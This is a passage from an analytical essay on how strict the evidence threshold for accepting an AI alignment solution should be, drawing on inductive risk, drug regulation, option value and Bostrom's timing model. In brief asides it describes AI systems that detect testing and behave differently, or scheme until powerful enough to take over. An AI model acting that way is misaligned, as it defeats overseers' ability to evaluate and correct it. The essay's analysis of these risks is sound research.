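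Using AI reviewers from different companies may therefore not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers can share biases and that fields can share methods and concepts. They consider having an AI agent pick out a few decisive papers, which would make it easier to see how the evidence overlaps. But people would then have to trust the agent to choose the right papers.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models' scores on 33 alignment evaluations and found that the scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.107 on average. It is mildly encouraging that the evaluations don't all measure the same thing, but this doesn't show that they fail independently. Two evaluations can measure quite different behaviours and both be useless against a model that can detect when it is being tested.

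### Picking the winner

Developers usually test more than one solution. If they test 20 unsound solutions with a test that lets through 10% of such solutions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Suppose the 20 solutions are variants of one idea, which either works or doesn't, and a developer announces that one of them has passed. This is very weak evidence that the idea works, because at least one pass was almost certain if it does and 88% likely if it doesn't. Someone who started with a 50% chance that the idea doesn't work should lower it only to about 47%. But if the developer adds that the other 19 failed, that is strong evidence against the idea, because nearly all of them should have passed if it worked. Anyone judging the result needs to know how many solutions the developer tried.

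AIs that do alignment research can try many solutions, which raises the chance that an unsound one passes the audit. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions while working to align a stronger model. If 50 of them had been unsound, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would have been over 99%.

The usual remedy is to give the winning solution a new test that wasn't used to choose it. This works well against solutions that pass by luck. The chance that any of 20 unsound solutions would pass four independent tests is about 0.2%. But a new test can't catch a fault that every test misses. If 1% of unsound solutions have such a fault, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 has one and passes every test.

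### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far p has come from a calculation, and the calculation may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

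P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. One in a thousand may be too low for the chance of a flaw, since one estimate is that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would deserve retraction under close scrutiny.

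Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that it is flawed somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, and nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the error did no harm.

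Some physicists have spoken of probabilities far lower than one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable.

If a report is flawed and its risk estimate is already close to zero, the true risk could be much higher than estimated but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that when the estimate is middling, a flaw might just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

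The threshold in the worked example is low enough for the same problem to arise, even though nobody puts the risk from an untested superintelligence at one in a billion. Suppose that, according to a safety case, the chance that a solution is unsound is 0.01%, well within the limit. If there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and a flawed case would mean a 20% chance that the solution is unsound, the overall chance is about 0.21%, twice the limit.

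Alignment looks worse than particle physics on the 20% figure. If a physicist's safety argument fails, the Earth will most likely still be fine, because most mistakes about physics don't lead to a machine that destroys planets. But if the safety case for a superintelligence fails, people may have lost their main reason for thinking the system was aligned.

It is also hard to make a long argument reliable enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of only seven parts from a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in every part. By the same arithmetic, 99.9% confidence would require reducing the doubt about each part to around 1 in 7,000. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach for parts that involve judgements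 about the future.

They assumed that every part had to hold and that the parts were independent. An argument can be much stronger if it supports the same claim in several ways. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. In case that was wrong, it also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach, though they didn't think the analysis should settle the question. A safety case for an AI system could similarly include one argument that the system is aligned and another that it could not take over if it weren't. The second argument may not be available for a superintelligence.

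### Who supplies the costs?

In the formula, the doubt p is supposed to come from evidence, while L and C depend on what people value. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep their assessment of evidence separate from values.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought scientists could not accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they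 had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a monkey but not for a child, so no single verdict could suit both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, each can apply their own threshold.

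Jeffrey's advice suits alignment well in two respects. A 1% doubt about a solution might be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot but reckless for a system that could take over, so it makes little sense to declare the solution "accepted" in general. Following the advice also prevents a developer's commercial hopes from influencing the threshold, provided that somebody else chooses it.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, which also requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, starting with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. Anyone who tries to estimate how likely a new alignment method is to work on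 a superintelligence still faces this problem.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, seems to have the better reply to Jeffrey, which is that values affect the number long before anyone reports it. One of her examples is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. Dioxins look safer if pathologists count borderline growths as harmless than if they count them as cancer. In 1990, seven experts working at the request of the paper industry settled their disagreements by majority vote, and their count led Maine to relax its rules.

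Alignment audits have borderline cases too, such as an answer that may have been deceptive or just badly worded. A judge model that grades such answers needs instructions that favour one reading or the other. A lenient grader produces a lower p, and a board that applies a strict threshold to that p will be less strict than it thinks. Jeffrey's division of labour still seems worth having, but the people who report the doubt should also say how they treated the borderline cases. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that scientists who advise governments cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements.

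It also helps to choose the threshold before seeing the results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way of certifying AI systems that requires someone to state publicly what failure rate is acceptable before certification begins. Engineers who follow the safety standard IEC 61508 already have to set the required level of safety before they design a system. Developers of the most advanced AI models have no comparable standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for deciding whether a model's overall risk is acceptable are underdeveloped, and that safety margins are often missing.

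### What drug regulators could do differently

Medicine is a rare case where researchers have put numbers on both errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects a trial that would let through no more than 2.5% of ineffective drugs, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which error rate would do the least harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's.

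In an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain how they estimated the harm from each kind of error. They scored the severity of each disease between 0 and 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and treated this score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects, they used the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07. They assumed that half of all drugs tested are effective. They also counted the harm done during the trial to patients who receive a useless drug and to everyone waiting for a good one.

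The error rate differs from the doubt in the threshold formula, although the two are related. For pancreatic cancer, C is 0.71 and L is 0.07, so the formula allows doubt of up to 91%. A drug that probably doesn't work can pass, because the patients have so little to lose. But most approved drugs would pass by more than a narrow margin. With the working paper's error rates, about 22% of the drugs approved for pancreatic cancer would be ineffective.

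Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease a conventional trial would be ideal for, given its 2.5% error rate and 90% chance of approving a drug that works. The disease would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, and would be milder than any of the 25 deadly diseases they studied. The FDA's standard may still be right, since the agency may reasonably weigh harm from a drug it approved more heavily than harm from the disease. But the calculation shows what values the standard implies, so that people can argue about them.

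Regulators have been slow to abandon the fixed error rate. The FDA has issued guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first method listed in the guidance for setting the standard for success is to match the conventional error rate.

For an AI system that could take over, L is far larger than C on most estimates, so the same reasoning makes the threshold much stricter. The general lesson for alignment is that one fixed standard will be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. Nobody judging a superintelligence will have two advantages that were available for drugs. National statistics measure how much harm diseases do, and a regulator who approves a bad drug can withdraw it and learn from the mistake.

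### What if the loss is infinite?

Human extinction would end every present life and prevent every future one, which some people might call an infinite loss. If L is infinite, the highest acceptable probability of failure, C/(C + L), is zero. Each passed test improves the odds by only a finite factor, so the probability of failure never reaches zero, and the rule would never allow anyone to accept a solution. It would forbid a solution with a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of failing just as it would forbid one with an even chance.

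Ord and colleagues faced a version of this objection. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to prohibit everything. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do it, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for superintelligence, because people can describe in some detail how a misaligned system might take over.

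Their work on the collider offers a more useful answer by treating the loss as enormous but finite. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics, the chance of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. That standard is very strict, but better arguments could meet it. Any finite loss L sets a limit in the same way, so a defender of strict standards only has to say how large L is.

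*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. It mentions the Pascal's mugging objection, that anyone could then block anything by claiming a big enough catastrophe, and replies that the probabilities people actually give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reason to take the danger seriously now, but it doesn't establish when to stop being strict. If years of research brought the doubt down to one in a billion, the objection would apply again, and only a finite L could answer it.

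Another rule, minimax, is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. It would also forbid acceptance if the worst case of rejecting is milder. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible. But he suspected that people should be as cautious as possible in some situations, and regretted that nobody had worked out which ones. Alignment might well be one of them, since a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nature, could be an intelligent opponent.

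Rejecting a solution also carries some probability r of the same catastrophe, because a rival may still build a misaligned superintelligence. If L is infinite, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't rank them. If L is finite but far larger than everything else at stake, people should choose the option with the smaller probability of catastrophe, which means accepting if p is less than r. That would explain why Yudkowsky would settle for a system with a nearly even chance of causing mass death. He is about as worried as anyone about false acceptance, but he expects the alternative to be worse.

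## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

The threshold C/(C + L) compares accepting a solution now with rejecting it for good. In practice, people can often wait and learn more before deciding. Accepting irreversibly gives up that opportunity, so its value should count against accepting.

### The value of an open choice

Economists first worked out this question for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a wilderness if nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests.

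Suppose a city can build a road through an old forest either now or in ten years. Over the first ten years, the road would bring a net benefit of $3 million. Its later effects depend on how much people come to care about old forests. They are equally likely to care little, in which case the road brings another $10 million, or a lot, in which case it does $8 million of net harm. Nobody can restore the forest once the road is built.

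On average, building now is worth (in millions)

3 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 4

That is better than never building. But if the city waits ten years, it will know how people feel, and it will build only if they care little. Waiting is therefore worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The city should wait, even though this costs it $3 million in early benefits. This is true even if the city doesn't dislike risk, because both figures are simple averages. Waiting is worth more because it lets the city avoid the bad outcome and keep the good one. If the forest could grow back at once and for free, building now would be worth $8 million, since the city could remove the road after ten years if people turned out to care. It would then have no reason to wait.

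Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Planners who did this for the road would count its later effects as a $1 million gain and see no benefit in waiting.

The information raises the value of waiting from $1 million to $5 million, so it is worth $4 million to a city that waits. Waiting also loses $3 million of early benefits, which leaves the city $1 million better off than if it had built now. Economists have used the name "option value" for both the $4 million and this net gain of $1 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two ideas are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they differ: the first is the value of learning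 to somebody who waits, and the second is the net value of waiting, which is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to wait.

### How much the bar rises

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now gains the firm $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains it $386 on average, in today's money.

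Pindyck's rule is that a firm should invest only if a project is worth more than its cost plus the value of the option that the firm gives up by investing. Business schools usually teach a rule that leaves out the option. The factory fails Pindyck's test because it is worth $1,100, which is less than its $800 cost plus the $386 option.

If a project's value V keeps fluctuating at random, the firm should wait until it reaches a certain multiple of the cost I:

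V = I × β/(β − 1)

Here β is a number above 1 that shrinks as the future gets more uncertain. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and the finished project would pay out 4% of its value each year. If the project's value typically varies by 20% a year, β is 2 and the firm should invest only once the project is worth twice its cost. If the value varies by 30%, the project must be worth about 2.8 times its cost.

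The same reasoning makes the threshold for an alignment solution stricter. Suppose false acceptance is 1,000 times as bad as false rejection, so the one-off limit on doubt is about 0.1%. Another year of testing would catch 90% of unsound solutions and wrongly fail 1% of sound ones. If the solution is sound, the year's delay would also cost 5% of what people would lose by rejecting it for good. Testing then prevents an expected loss of 0.9pL and costs about 0.06(1 − p)C, so people should accept without it only if

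0.9pL < 0.06(1 − p)C

This lowers the limit on doubt from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,000. If a developer started with 1% doubt and its solution passed one such test each year, its doubt would fall below the one-off limit of 1 in 1,000 after two years. The developer should still run a third test, but a fourth would not be worth the delay. This matches the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), which is to commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that would arrive.

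### When there is no point in waiting

Waiting helps only if it brings information and people can still choose afterwards. If Pindyck's firm waited a year without learning the new price, the project would be worth about $273 today, less than the $300 from building now. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build, because $300 is better than nothing. Pindyck's example of a now-or-never choice is a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one.

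The information must also be important enough to justify the delay. Pindyck's firm should build at once if the price has more than an 88% chance of rising, or if the factory costs less than $642. Preferences matter too. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that irreversibility justifies extra caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but may not for people who are very reluctant to give up benefits today for later ones.

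An AI company could fail to meet either of the two main conditions. If it postpones a decision but assigns nobody to study the solution, it will know little more when the delay ends. If it studies the solution carefully but a rival launches a superintelligence first, its own decision may no longer matter.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw that would emerge at a random time, and sectors already using it might then be unable to switch back. People learn by watching whether a disaster has happened, and each year without one makes them more confident that none is coming.

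As long as no disaster has happened, a sector should use the new technology if

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

On the left, N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The difference is the extra output the sector gains each year by switching.

On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology has the flaw, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it does, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back after a disaster. Their product is the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology.

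The square bracket contains the loss from getting stuck. Its first part is the output that the old technology would have produced from then on. In the second part, d is the damage for each unit of the new technology's quality, so (d − α)N is the damage minus what the technology still produces. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which the old and new technologies improve. Dividing a yearly amount by ρ − g gives the present value of a stream that grows at rate g forever.

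In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the sectors with the least to lose should switch to the new technology first, and all sectors should have switched after about 40 years if no flaw appears. The example starts with a 20% probability that the new technology has a flaw, which would take 20 years on average to appear. The damage would range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. If no flaw appears, the probability that one exists falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

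If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the counterintuitive result that faster improvement calls for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, so the harm from being stuck with it grows faster. Also, most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

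With a discount rate of 4%, faster improvement reduces ρ − g_N from 1.4% to 0.2%, which makes the damage term in the adoption condition seven times as large for technology of the same quality. A sector where the damage would be three times output should switch after about 35 years if improvement is slower and about 48 years if it is faster.

This result depends on the damage being large. If a flawed technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner. The exact dates are also unreliable because they depend on rough guesses about the danger. Still, the model gives a clear reason to adopt gradually and not to treat rapid progress as a reason to hurry. It also implies that firms will adopt too early if other people bear part of the damage.

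### If knowledge comes only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use.

Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage d. The technology is harmful with probability μ. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period. If the technology is harmful, the chance that people find out during the first period equals the share of full adoption they have chosen, so it rises from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

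Suppose adopting the solution has a benefit of 1, the possible damage is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. If nobody could learn anything more, people should adopt whenever the benefit exceeds the expected damage, which happens when the probability of harm is below one in three.

Now suppose that people learn by use and can reverse their decision. Full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

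In the first period, people receive the benefit and risk the damage. In the second, they continue only if the technology has proved harmless, which has a probability of 1 − μ. The total is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/3.9 ≈ 0.49

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give about 0.90, but the payoff requires a plus.) If the probability of harm is 40%, people lose 0.2 on average in the first period but expect to gain 0.54 in the second because they will know whether to continue, so using the technology is worth it as an experiment.

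If people can't reverse their decision, they have to keep whatever they adopted in the first period. Full adoption is then the best choice only up to

μ = b/((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1/4.8 ≈ 0.21

Above this limit, people should adopt the technology only partly at first and expand if no harm appears. If the probability of harm is 30%, for instance, the best first step is about 59% of full adoption. Above about 37%, they should not adopt it at all. (The draft's formula puts this last limit at 42%, but between 37% and 42% adopting nothing does better.)

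The table gives the limits on the probability of harm for the same benefit, damage and discount factor. The last row assumes a lab with a 50% chance of detecting any harm that exists.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Adopt fully up to 33% | Adopt fully up to 33% |
| By using the technology | Adopt fully up to 49% | Adopt fully up to 21%, and partly up to about 37% |
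| From a lab | Adopt fully up to 33%; from there to 50%, wait for the lab's result | Adopt fully up to 26%; from there to 50%, wait for the lab's result |

*Economic Policy* published Gans's paper and a summary of it, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. According to the summary, the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when only real use reveals harm. That is right for reversible decisions, where the limit rises from 33% to 49%. For irreversible decisions, learning by use makes people who would have adopted fully more cautious, and it makes some who would have stayed away willing to try a little. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing AI development.

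### Which model fits an alignment solution?

Gans's reversible case fits the early stages fairly well, because a developer can still withdraw its AI system and real use reveals faults that tests miss. A developer that waited for certainty before allowing any use would miss some of the best evidence.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a procedure for this kind of decision. A regulator first chooses between releasing a system immediately and trying it in a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's study of companies that adopt AI, concludes that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. But the lessons have to apply to the full system.

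Lab results for an alignment solution may not carry over to real use. Gans expects lab results to carry over when the process people study stays the same in real use, as it roughly does for medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A capable AI system might also behave differently in a lab if it recognises that it is in one.

Learning by use fails in a different way at the last step, when people first give a system enough power to take over. In Gans's irreversible case, adopting fully at once is worth (1 + δ)(b − μd), the same as if nobody learned anything. People find out whether the technology is harmful, but too late to change their decision. The last step therefore has no value as an experiment.

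Partial use is informative only if the harm can appear on a small scale. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to use. This seems reasonable for misinformation or job losses, but a scheming system might behave perfectly until it had enough power to win. In that case, giving it more power in small steps would increase the danger, and people would learn little from it.

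Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closer to the last step, because the damage may be irreversible and people can learn before they commit. But in their model, every year without damage makes people more confident, which overstates how much they would learn here. Such years reveal little while AI systems are too weak to take over. People learn about alignment mainly through research. They would learn more from one year in which researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden aims than from ten years that merely passed without damage.

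Some of the people who most want to wait also doubt that tests on contained systems reveal much about powerful ones. The less they think these tests reveal, the less they can expect to gain by waiting for more of them. In Gans's model, people who cannot reverse their decision should adopt fully up to a 33% probability of harm if they will learn nothing, but only up to 21% if they will learn by use. A pessimist about testing can still oppose acceptance because the possible loss is so large, or favour waiting for a different kind of research. But the option value argument for delay is strongest for people who expect the next round of evidence to be informative.

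### When waiting is irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts much of this argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He thinks regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing a harm later if it would be irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. But he objects to applying this principle to one side only, because irreversible harms are sometimes "on all sides of social problems".

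Delaying AI could cause several irreversible losses. Patients may die before a cure arrives. A careful developer that waits may permanently lose its lead to a careless one. A war or an engineered pandemic may happen that an aligned system could have prevented.

Viscusi (1985) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*. People should start with less if they may be unable to cut back later, and with more if they may be unable to expand later. If both are true, irreversibility can push the best decision either way. So the irreversibility of acceptance is not enough on its own to justify waiting.

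In the road example, waiting was worth $5 million and building now was worth $4 million. That ranking can easily change if someone else might build houses along the route while the city waits, which would prevent the city from ever building its road. The city should build now if the chance of this is above 20%, or above 10% if losing the route would also cost it $5 million. A developer worried about rivals is in the second situation, because a rival that launches a misaligned superintelligence would do far more harm than just taking away the developer's own choice.

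Waiting is easier to reverse than accepting, since people can usually still accept the solution after a year's delay. But the losses from waiting grow every year, and people may learn less from each further year of research. How long to wait therefore matters as much as whether to wait, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in detail.

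## How much delay is worth a lower risk of catastrophe?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out when people should launch a superintelligence on a person-affecting view, which here means that all that matters is how long and how well the people now alive will live. On an impersonal view, people who might exist in the future count too, so human extinction is far worse. The same evidence about an alignment solution can justify launching within months on the person-affecting view and waiting for decades on the impersonal one.

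Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will do so without it, and every day of delay adds to the chance of dying before the operation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that everyone will die without one. About 170,000 people die each day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

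### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, which is the world's life expectancy of roughly 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With an aligned superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 years on average.

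If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold C/(C + L) gives the same answer. The average person loses 40 years of life if an unsound solution is accepted and 1,360 if a sound one is rejected, so the highest acceptable probability that the solution is unsound is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. False rejection is 34 times as bad as false acceptance here because everyone now alive was going to die anyway.

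The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe depends on how much people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The tolerable probability of misalignment also depends on how bad failure would be. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the limit could be even higher than 97%. Some readers worried instead that people could end up in permanent servitude or worse, but the model contains no outcome worse than death. If failure were as bad as success is good, so that L was also 1,360 years, the limit would be 50%.

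### Waiting for a safer launch

People can also launch later, once research has made it safer. Suppose the risk is p₀ today and safety research reduces it at a steady rate r. While people wait, they die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. If people launch after t years, their life expectancy is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

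The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

With no safety progress, r is zero and the limit is again 97%. The table gives the limit for other rates of progress, along with the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

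| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if it starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
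| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years instead of 31.4, a slip that one reader found by recalculating the table.)

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If research cuts it by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it to 49.5%, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 50% to 49.3%, so it is better not to wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the same wait raises that chance to 53.6%, and it is worth waiting more than nine years. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance even more, but after 20 months the risk is down to 1% and further waiting can add little.

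The shorter delays in the table are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die during them. At the model's death rate of one in 40 a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%, because most people are young enough to have decades left. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, people facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 11 years, until the risk reaches 6%, rather than the eight months in Bostrom's model. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still years long. The 97% figure does not change, because it depends only on the average length of life.

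### How much is a distant year worth?

Few people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year, so Bostrom discounts future years, usually at 3% a year. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people have without one are worth about 18. Success would then less than double the value of the life people already expect, so the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

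He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which raises the limit to 72%. Finally, he allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom represents this with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where x is the discounted amount of good life a person gets and γ measures their aversion to risk. He uses a γ of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which makes twice as much life only about 1.67 times as valuable. The limit then falls to 61%.

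Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Highest risk for launching now rather than never | Delay from 20% risk, falling 10% a year | From 50%, falling 10% a year | From 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
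| Risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result. That seems right when safety progress is fast, since most of the delays differ by only a few years. When progress is slow, changing the discount rate can change the answer from launching at once to waiting 29 years, and philosophers have never agreed on the right rate.

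Even when they are risk-averse, people in the model accept much higher risks than most safety engineers would. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch when it is still 21%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they launch at 48%.

But a better outcome justifies only so much risk. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, people would still wait if waiting improved their chances of reaching it, because reaching it would be all they cared about. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, nobody should launch while the risk is above about 34%, however good the outcome would be.

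### Why a late pause is worth more

So far Bostrom has assumed that safety research proceeds at a constant pace and that people could launch a superintelligence today. His next model separates the time developers need to build a sufficiently capable system from any pause they choose to take before launching it.

He expects safety research to speed up once that system exists, because researchers can examine its weights, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, rather than guess what it will be like. But they will make the easiest improvements first, so he divides the pause into four periods of progressively slower progress. In one of his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on.

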